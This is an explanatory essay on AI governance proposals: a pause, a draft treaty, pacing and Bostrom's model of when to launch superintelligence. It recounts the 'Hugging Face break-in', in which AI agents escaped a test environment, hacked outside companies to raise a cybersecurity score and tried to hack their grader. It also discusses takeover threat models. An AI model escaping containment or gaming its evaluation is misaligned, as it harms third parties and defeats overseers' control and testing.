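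In November Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. Until that day he had also advised several AI companies on safety. Constantin (2026), in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*, reports that Hendrycks used to prefer narrow technical rules but gave up on them because the companies had blocked them for years. Under his proposal companies could still sell access to existing models and train specialised ones, such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They would spend the pause making their models more reliable and helping to repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

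### A draft treaty

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a paper with a full draft treaty to show what a prohibition would involve in practice. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and each could veto changes to the rules. Members would promise not to develop superintelligence and to prevent any work that materially advances towards it. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

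Nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it, so the main limits apply to the amount of computation used in training, which developers measure by counting arithmetic operations.

| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| More than 10²³, to modify a model older than the treaty | Forbidden |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and developers may use only listed methods |
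| Less than 10²² | No permission needed |

The top limit on computation is low. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already used about three times that much to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. People could keep using those models. The drafters chose a low figure partly to leave a margin for error, because better methods get more capability out of the same computation.

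The draft also writes the burden of proof into law. Anyone who breaks the limits without authorisation counts as trying to build a superintelligence, whatever they say they are doing. If inspectors cannot tell what a set of AI chips is being used for, the owner must switch it off.

Verification starts with the chips, which are easier to find than software. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities open to inspection. A cluster of 16 would need about a week to reach the lowest threshold in the table and two years to reach the highest. New chips would be easy to track at first, because one Taiwanese company makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only one company, in the Netherlands, builds. Existing chips would be harder to track. Scher and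 colleagues think intelligence agencies could find data centres with 10,000 chips but might struggle to find clusters of fewer than 100, so the rule would be hardest to enforce for clusters just above the 16-chip limit.

Counting chips would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls threefold each year. The draft's highest threshold is a hundred times its lowest, so at that rate a developer could match a forbidden system after a little over four years with a training run too small to need permission. A single invention can also bring years of progress at once. The draft therefore restricts research into better general-purpose training methods and more efficient AI chips, but not work on particular applications such as medical diagnosis. Inspectors would interview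 researchers, keep track of where they work and rely on whistleblowers, to whom member states would offer asylum. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough to make such monitoring imaginable.

If a country keeps breaking the rules, the draft allows sanctions and then, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on AI facilities.

Scher and colleagues are fairly open about the drawbacks of their proposal. The world would lose benefits from better AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They admit that governments could abuse the monitoring, although they think an uncontrolled race would carry a greater risk of authoritarian rule. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea", and they accept that governments do not yet have the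 will to sign an agreement.

The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, existing AI systems did not seem capable enough to contribute much to building a superintelligence. The software work that AI systems were doing by late 2026 weakens that assumption. If running an existing model can advance AI research, inspectors have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive controls. Hendrycks's proposal has the same gap, since it would let companies go on selling access to their models.

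### Conditions for ending a halt

The draft treaty would last indefinitely. In their introduction to it, Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions: a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in controlling AI, an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong safeguards against misuse, and a single development project under global supervision. None of the draft's fifteen articles contains these conditions, and the restrictions would loosen only when the United States and China agreed.

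This omission is common. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026), a researcher at ETH Zürich, surveyed major arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that sets criteria for ending the whole agreement. They mostly say how a single country may leave. Finke then compared ways of deciding when to relax a limit on AI training. A good condition should track the real danger, and everyone should be able to tell when developers have met it, but Finke's ratings show that it is hard to get both.

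| Ground for relaxing the limit | Tracks the danger | Easy to verify | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Developers can prepare to race as soon as it arrives |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Safety under the limits says little about safety without them, and someone could stage an incident |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | It needs unprecedented cooperation and could itself become very powerful |
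| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Experts do not agree on what would be enough |

Finke recommends postponing the choice. The limits would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing them, which would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on the organisation's proposal, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave on four months' notice, instead of the twelve in the earlier draft, because a rival outside the agreement might build a large data centre in four months.

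Finke's plan is more likely to attract signatures, but it shifts the burden of proof to those who want the halt to continue. Governments have to agree on an extension, so a disagreement after five years would presumably end the halt, even if nobody had shown that going ahead was safe. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a disagreement between the United States and China keeps the halt in place.

### Consensus, permanence and collapse

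Someone would have to decide when scientists had reached a consensus. A simple majority would be a poor test. Most of the researchers in the 2023 survey put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%, but 9% would still be an enormous risk, even if every researcher agreed on it. Requiring near-unanimity would give a few determined sceptics a veto. Many of the people who know the most advanced systems best work for the companies that want to build the next ones.

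Governments could appoint a council of experts, but Finke expects them to hesitate to bind themselves to its verdict, because they may weigh unemployment or war differently from the council. The council could instead judge narrower questions, such as whether anyone can make a model produce harmful material. Finke gives an example of how such a narrow test can mislead. In about 3,000 hours of testing, no paid tester got one system to produce harmful output on all ten test tasks. When the system's developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

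The requirement for public support would let people refuse a superintelligence that scientists considered safe. That is reasonable, since people may not want machines to replace them even if the machines are harmless. But the 2025 statement does not specify whose support would count, and an American opinion poll is not a sufficient basis for ending a worldwide prohibition.

The scientific condition may also be impossible to meet. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that success with weaker systems tells us little about the first one that could defeat humanity, then even a long record of such successes would not show that the next step was safe. The evidence would have to come mainly from theory. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, where they used the book's argument to try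 out a method for checking whether decision-makers understand safety evidence. They write that the evidence may be direct measurements of the system where uncertainty is low, but may consist of structural and theoretical arguments where it is very high. They would expect a decision-maker to be able to explain and challenge such arguments and predict what follows from them, which few politicians could do now.

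So the strongest argument for starting a halt is also a reason to doubt that it could end. Supporters can avoid this problem by requiring a low risk, such as one below one in ten thousand, instead of certainty. But Scher and colleagues' conditions include no such figure, and nobody knows how to measure a risk that small for a machine that does not exist. Some critics add that safety researchers need the advanced systems to make progress.

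A halt could also continue after the reasons for it no longer applied. Either leading country could refuse to lift the halt because it expected to lose the race that followed, and companies or campaigners who benefited from the restrictions would lobby to keep them.

A halt could also collapse. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. A collapse might be worse than no halt if it set off a hurried race. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if developers carry on now, 2% if a halt lasts until they have shown how to proceed safely, and 15% if the halt collapses. If *h* is the chance that the halt lasts, the overall risk is 2*h* + 15(1 − *h*) per cent, which is below 10% only when *h* is above about 38%. If a collapse only returned the risk to 10%, any chance of the halt lasting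 would lower the overall risk.

The case for a halt depends heavily on how quickly a country could build a superintelligence after withdrawing from it. Scher and colleagues estimate that destroying the existing AI chips and the means of making them might delay that country by a decade or more. They chose instead to keep the chips running under supervision so that people could keep using today's AI, and they admit that this might leave the rest of the world little time to react.

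## The case for slowing and steering instead of stopping

Some people who take these dangers seriously still oppose a halt because they expect it to collapse or to leave the field to less careful developers. They would let development continue and try to influence which parts of the technology arrive first and how fast the dangerous ones advance.

### Changing the order of arrival

Nick Bostrom came up with the idea of differential technological development, which means putting protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he used it to explore how the danger from advanced AI depends on when it arrives relative to other technologies. His Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg gives a fuller analysis in *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter that builds on a 2022 paper with several co-authors.

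Sandberg starts from Bostrom's technology completion conjecture, which holds that as long as research continues, people will eventually gain every important capability that some possible technology could give them. He looked at a long list of bans, found none that was watertight, and expects that somebody will sooner or later develop the cheap, easily hidden technologies even if they are illegal. Banning one of these only delays it, and the outcome depends on what defences exist when it arrives. He points out that people could have invented vaccines before they began crossing oceans, which would have prevented the huge epidemics that followed Europeans to the New World.

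Protective technologies work in different ways:

- Safety technologies change the dangerous thing itself. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with locks that need a code, although the military disliked them and may have set the codes to a row of zeros.
- Defensive technologies leave the dangerous thing alone and protect people from it, as seat belts do.
- Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar panels do when they replace coal.

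For enhanced pathogens, Sandberg would put money into vaccines that work against a whole class of viruses, ideally before anyone makes a virus in that class more transmissible. He would also fund better screening of the DNA that laboratories order online. For AI, he wants methods of ensuring safety to exist before very powerful systems do, because he thinks disaster is likely if the systems come first.

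He gives more attention to speeding up helpful technologies than to slowing dangerous ones, partly because of the unilateralist's curse, the tendency of well-meaning actors to take a risky action too often when any one of them can take it alone. If fifty laboratories could each release a new organism, the one that most underestimates the danger could expose everyone to it. The same effect is useful for a vaccine, because only one funder has to see that it is worth having. Researchers also welcome new money far more than a ban.

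But speeding up a technology also takes time. The price of solar panels fell by about 20% each time total shipments doubled, over many years of persistent investment. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each brought a technology forward by perhaps a decade or more, but both used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget, which was spent because of rivalry between states.

### Telling protective work from dangerous work

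One objection is that people often cannot tell in advance which technologies are protective. Hiram Maxim said that his machine gun would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet scientist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials told him the work had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in designing the stealth bomber.

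Sandberg replies that the judgement is sometimes easy. A virus deliberately made more transmissible is dangerous because of its defining feature, and physicists knew long before 1945 that a nuclear bomb would be far more destructive than a chemical one. He accepts that the method works badly for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and hard to predict.

The objection is serious for AI because AI is a general-purpose technology. A tool that catches a model's errors, for example, also gives its developers a way to train a better model. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers how a government might make companies spend a fixed share of their computing power on safety. It warns that a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, because companies know far more than regulators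 do and most projects are probably a mixture of the two.

The group's solution is to make companies publish the code and results of everything they do with the safety share. A company that sneaked capability research into it would pay for the work and hand the benefits to its competitors. But companies would keep their best secret methods out of their safety experiments, which could make the experiments less relevant. The group would therefore start with about 5% of computing power and raise the share to perhaps 25% if the scheme worked.

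People also disagree about where superintelligence belongs in the order, and the principle of putting protection first doesn't settle whether it counts as protection. Some argue that a safe superintelligence would be the best protection against engineered pathogens and almost everything else, and that this is a reason to build it fairly soon. Sandberg reports this argument without endorsing it.

### How the AI industry came to talk about pacing

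In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for AI is simple, requiring little more than data and computing power, so if one company held back, others would build the same thing almost as quickly. Even if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian states would keep going, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop.

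Amodei did see room for "a slight moderation" in AI development. He argued that democracies could gain a lead of a few years by denying authoritarian states advanced chips and the equipment to make them, and could use some of that time to build AI more carefully. The lead would end because those states would eventually make their own chips. Amodei had read Joy's essay when it first appeared. He called the issues it raised surprisingly prescient, but he did not think giving up whole areas of technology was the answer.

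Opinion in the industry shifted over the following months. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic called in June for a mechanism to allow a globally coordinated pause, and disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of its code. On 21 July OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two companies to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI temporarily paused its training.

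Later that month, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They said no company or country could easily slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

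So the signatories asked for the option to slow down, without asking anyone to use it yet. This made the statement easy to sign, because even someone who considers a slowdown premature can want one to be possible. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* identifies three claims behind the statement: that AI companies are close to fully automating their research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that an option to slow down is a good response. The signatories are well placed to judge how close their companies are to automating research, but they have no special expertise in whether governments could carry out a slowdown. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, commented that a bad implementation could make things worse.

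On 12 September Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "We must slow the pace" (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system grading them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

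Amodei also explained why he had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their faults would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, researchers could learn plenty from the models. He thought that if developers had an extra year or two before models reached critical capability, and used it for safety research, they could greatly reduce the risk.

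This explains why slowing down had become more useful, but in January he had objected that it was impossible. He dealt with that objection mainly by proposing only a small slowdown. He wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies led China's, because any further slowdown would let Chinese projects pull ahead. His September position was therefore closer to the "slight moderation" of January than it sounded.

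He proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. He also proposed that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, though they might need relief from antitrust law to do so. Under his proposal, governments would also seek agreement with authoritarian states, as far as anyone can check compliance.

Three rivals backed Dario Amodei within hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right," Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta pushed back against a coordinated slowdown. Altman said progress would still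 be rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be", and OpenAI joined Anthropic in promising to admit outside evaluators.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know their talk of slowing down was an election-season stunt or a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that suit the established companies. This was a hard test for companies that had just said nobody could risk slowing down alone. It was also unclear what would count as passing. In November, Leicht (2026) still complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knew what pacing meant or how to carry it out.

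### Amodei's proposals of November 2026

Amodei (2026) gave a more specific answer in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. He argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore objects to thinking of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He believes that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

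Amodei is surely right that the odds are not fixed, but this doesn't count against a pause, which might also improve them. His more important claim is that careful work can make the risk very small while development continues. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for what is coming.

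Amodei wants legislation to include at least five elements:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test the models.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company with roughly the access of an employee.
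4. A speed limit would prevent AI from building its own successors without human involvement.
5. Government and industry would pace the frontier as a whole.

He would also let the government block the training, internal use or release of a model if the risk to the public was unacceptable. States could pass stricter laws in most areas.

The speed limit is the most original of these. Companies already use AI to improve AI in mundane ways, such as writing code that filters training data. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, which builds the next one, while no human intervenes or understands the process. Amodei proposes to separate the two with a waiting period. For the first 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use that model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

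Anthropic took two steps on its own. It would try a 14-day version of the waiting period with each model that advances the frontier. It had also already delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

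Outsiders could not easily tell how much Anthropic was giving up. In the comments on StanislavKrym's (2026) LessWrong post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader wondered whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and was about to use its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which would be a sacrifice.

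Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits will be great, and that it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop developing it if the company no longer believed it could do so safely.

### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project published its response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the next day. Lifland calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction and supports the first three elements of his legislation. But the group estimates, using its model of AI progress, that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because only the pretraining run has to wait while the company's other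 research continues.

The group expects more from the waiting period, and even more from limiting the computing power companies use to make AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) suggests a cap of 15%, with independent auditors checking how companies use their chips. Such audits would also have answered the LessWrong reader's question about Anthropic.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
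|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day waiting period for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| A 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research, and 3.5–5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
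| A 15% cap on computing power for capability research, from January 2027 | About a year until an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself |

These are rough estimates from the group's own model, which assumes that AI will soon do most AI research. The figures for the 60–90-day wait also assume, generously, that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Still, delaying the start of one training run plausibly achieves much less than a rule that applies to every new model.

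Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international agreement to slow down. One of the two agreements he suggests is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume work as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China down.

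### What Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about

Supporters of a pause and supporters of pacing have more in common than those labels suggest. Neither side wants China to build superintelligence first, and each has said what would change its mind. Amodei, who favors pacing, would continue AI development unless he became convinced that safe AI was impossible, and Lifland, who favors a pause, would stop it unless China refused a deal.

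Most of the dispute is about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would help greatly, while Lifland thinks many years are necessary, even with AI helping to do the safety research. The United States leads China by months, which might allow for much of the slowdown Amodei wants but would fall far short of the one Lifland wants. Lifland therefore considers an agreement with China probably essential, while Amodei, on Lifland's reading, thinks a domestic slowdown could be enough. In August the AI Futures Project gave illustrative figures that put the chance of an AI takeover at perhaps 75% if AI development went at full speed, and still about 40% if the United States regulated its own companies as strictly as it could while staying ahead of China.

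Neither side has strong evidence about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei relies on lessons from today's models, which he calls an almost endless gold mine of insight. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, few of those lessons will carry over to a superintelligence.

They also disagree about what China would do. Amodei assumes Chinese developers would continue at their own speed and overtake anyone who paused. The AI Futures Project replies that much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods, so slower American progress would slow China too. If that is right, the United States could pause for longer than the size of its lead suggests without being overtaken, though probably not for many years.

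Finally, they disagree about whether people would recognise a dangerous model in time. Amodei sees promise in blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares such a plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge. Even if the driver knows where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected. Westover adds that nobody yet knows how to show that a model capable of great harm is safe, so auditors would be making contestable judgements while companies pressed them to approve the models.

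Westover concedes that such a system could also err by stopping development for too long. But he thinks a company that makes a real sacrifice now is easier to believe than one that promises to stop later. By that reasoning, Anthropic's small steps have some value beyond the days they gain. Lifland welcomes the 14-day wait partly as practice.

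## The case for going ahead: what waiting costs

A pause or a slowdown would postpone the good that superintelligence might do, and people it could have saved would die in the meantime. Max More raised this objection against Joy in 2000. Bostrom (2026) turned it into a calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and argued that people now alive would often do well to accept a high risk of catastrophe to get superintelligence soon. His argument surprised many readers because he had done much to make human extinction a serious academic subject.

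### Risky surgery instead of Russian roulette

Bostrom thinks it is misleading to compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, as several writers have, because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette goes on living, while people who refuse superintelligence will die anyway. In response to Yudkowsky and Soares's title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he says one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone else is on course to die within decades.

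He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without a bypass, the patient can expect to live a few more months, with a small but growing risk of death each day. The operation might kill the patient on the table or give them many more years in better health. Waiting for a more skilful surgeon could make sense, but the patient might die first.

The comparison fits only a technology that might cure the illness. Nobody expects mirror bacteria to end ageing, so Bostrom's argument gives no reason to build them. The argument also leaves out the difference Jonas thought mattered most, which is that people who die one at a time leave children behind, while extinction leaves nobody. Bostrom sets this aside by adopting a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. He left the interests of future generations for later work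 and wrote that his analysis does not, by itself, support any particular policy.

### Where the 97% comes from

Suppose people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. Bostrom gets this figure by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding. Suppose also that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing, giving everyone the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties. About 0.07% of such people die each year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. At that constant rate, people would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400.

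If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, life expectancy after the launch is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years whenever

*x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence improved medicine without curing ageing, and people could expect 60 more years of life instead of 40, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. It would rise to 67% if each of those 60 years were also twice as good as a year now.

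The calculation also assumes that everybody gets the longer life. One commenter on the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Bostrom posted on LessWrong doubted this, expecting the rich to keep the treatments for themselves. If only a tenth of people got 1,400 years and the rest still had 40, the average would be 176 years and the threshold about 77%. The other nine tenths would be risking their lives without gaining any extra years.

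### When another year's wait pays

In practice developers could also launch later, when safety research has made success more likely. Bostrom's timing model gives every person now alive a constant yearly death rate before launch, *m*₀ = 1/40 or 2.5%, and a much lower one after a successful launch, *m*₁ = 1/1,400 or about 0.07%. The probability *P* that a launch kills everyone falls by a fixed proportion each year. If the launch happens after *t* years, a person can expect to live for

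*E*(*t*) = (1 − *e*^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + *e*^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *P*(*t*))/*m*₁ years.

The part before the plus sign is the ordinary life that people can expect before the launch. The rest multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that would follow. Differentiating *E*(*t*) shows that it is still rising, so that a further wait is worthwhile, as long as *P* is falling each year by more than

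*m*₀(1 − *P*) − *m*₁.

During a year of waiting, 2.5% of people die who would otherwise have had a 1 − *P* chance of a very long life. In return, people get another year of ordinary life for certain, which is worth only 1/1,400 of a very long life. When *P* is 20%, the expression comes to 2.5% × 0.8 − 0.07%, or about 1.9 percentage points, so waiting another year is worthwhile if it would lower the risk from 20% to about 18% or less.

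Scher and colleagues consider a 10% risk of extinction enough to justify a halt. In Bostrom's model, waiting at that level of risk is worthwhile only if safety research removes about a fifth of the risk each year. If progress is slower, launching immediately is the best choice in the model.

The table gives the best waiting times for a selection of starting risks. The yearly falls in risk are proportional, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 20% to 18%.

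| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 95% risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A LessWrong commenter who programmed the model found the mistake, and Bostrom's formula gives the corrected figure.

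The best wait is short when safety research is very fast, because it soon removes most of the risk, and when it is so slow that waiting achieves little. The best wait is longest when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow but still useful. If the starting risk is 99% and safety research makes no progress, the best choice is never to launch.

The model overstates the harm of a short wait. Its 2.5% death rate implies about 200 million deaths among the world's eight billion people in the first year, but the actual 170,000 deaths a day add up to about 62 million. The real figure is lower because most people are young enough to have decades left. At *P* = 20%, using the real death rate lowers the fall in risk needed to justify a first year of waiting from 1.9 percentage points to a little over half a point. People now alive would die at a higher rate as they aged, so they would still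 lose a great deal from a wait of several decades.

### Discounting, better lives and aversion to risk

Bostrom then relaxes some of his simplifying assumptions. Many people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year, so he discounts future years by 3% a year. He also tries assuming that life after the launch is twice as good as life now.

Bostrom also adjusts the model for diminishing returns from extra years of life. Most people would refuse a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once, which suggests that they value the added years less than the years they already expect. Bostrom uses a curve from health economics in which doubling the length of a life raises its value by about two thirds. The estimates behind the curve presumably come from choices about lives of ordinary length, and no one knows whether they hold for lives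 lasting centuries.

The next table shows the effect when safety research lowers the risk by 10% a year. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Assumptions | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 80% risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic timing model | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With 3% discounting | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
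| With life twice as good after launch | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| With diminishing returns | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The 97% figure assumes that people care as much about the year 3000 as about next year. Discounting the future lowers it sharply. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk in a choice between launching now and never launching therefore drops from 97% to 44%. If life after the launch is twice as good, it rises to 72%.

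Even with all these changes, the risk at launch can be high. Someone who starts with a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year would wait 8.4 years and then launch with a 21% chance of killing everyone.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and may not live to see a later launch, so Bostrom thinks they should usually want an earlier one. Governments that give extra weight to the worst off have a further reason to hurry. He rejects one argument for waiting, that a person who has reached about seventy has had a full life and gains little from more years. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but patients so reluctant to give up time might be just as reluctant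 to gamble all they have left.

Waiting would also do less harm if medicine improved without superintelligence. In Bostrom's example, we become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. Most people alive could then expect to survive a wait of 50 years, and it might be worth waiting that long for a much safer launch. A LessWrong commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although it could change his answer completely. The complaint is fair, and it matters for the design of a halt because the specialised models that Hendrycks would still allow might bring some of the medical benefits without superintelligence.

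### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research, which he calls a "safety windfall", once developers have a system that they could turn into a superintelligence. Until then, researchers must work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once the system exists, they can study it directly, run it under restrictions, watch how it fails as they slowly raise its abilities, and use it to help with the research. Progress would slow later as the easy problems ran out.

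In his examples, the risk falls by 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the system exists, 25% a year for the next year, 5 or 10% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on. The risk therefore falls by nearly half in the first 1.3 years. If the system existed today and launching it now had a 20% chance of killing everyone, the best plan would be to pause for 1.3 years and then launch, at a risk of about 10%.

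This is also an argument for hurrying before the pause, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system would normally arrive in five years and the starting risk is again 20%. If developers could speed up its arrival, they would do best in the model to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, launching 3.7 years before it would otherwise have arrived.

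He also considers the case where developers do not know the risk and have to learn about it from tests. A fixed launch date is then worse than launching early if the system keeps passing and holding back if it keeps failing. The gain in his examples never exceeds about 4%, partly because he assumes infrequent tests that cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. He adds that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

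The windfall is plausible, and it fits Amodei's view that safety research became more useful as models improved. But Bostrom supports it with arguments rather than measurements, and his percentages are illustrative. Many of his best pauses last exactly 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, the points at which he assumes one phase ends and a slower one begins. Those lengths therefore depend on his assumptions about how long the most useful research takes.

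A more serious weakness is that the model puts all the danger at the launch and none in the months of study before it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the system is dangerous as soon as it exists, because it might overcome the people studying it. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in could not threaten humanity, but the incident shows that a test environment may fail to contain the system being tested.

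Competition is another obstacle to a late pause. The leading developers are only months apart, so no company could pause for 1.3 years and stay ahead. His strategy therefore requires rivals to agree to pause just when the prize is closest. He accepts that a leader can pause only until a competitor catches up, and hopes that a clear enough danger might persuade the competitor to stop too.

### How a pause could do harm

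Besides the lives lost to delay, Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or even a campaign for one, might backfire. Some of the more important ones are:

- Governments pause too early, nothing seems to come of it, and people are less willing to pause again when it would help.
- Badly written rules keep companies busy with paperwork and slow down useful products without lowering the real risk.
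- The work moves to secret projects or less careful countries, or into the military under an exemption for national security.
- Chips and training methods keep improving while training is on hold, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends.
- The system for enforcing a pause gives somebody far too much power.
- A short pause becomes permanent, and nobody ever gets the benefits.

The last of these could happen without anyone intending it. Each time the launch date arrived, the people in charge might be healthy enough to prefer a little more delay, and other healthy people would replace them before they grew old.

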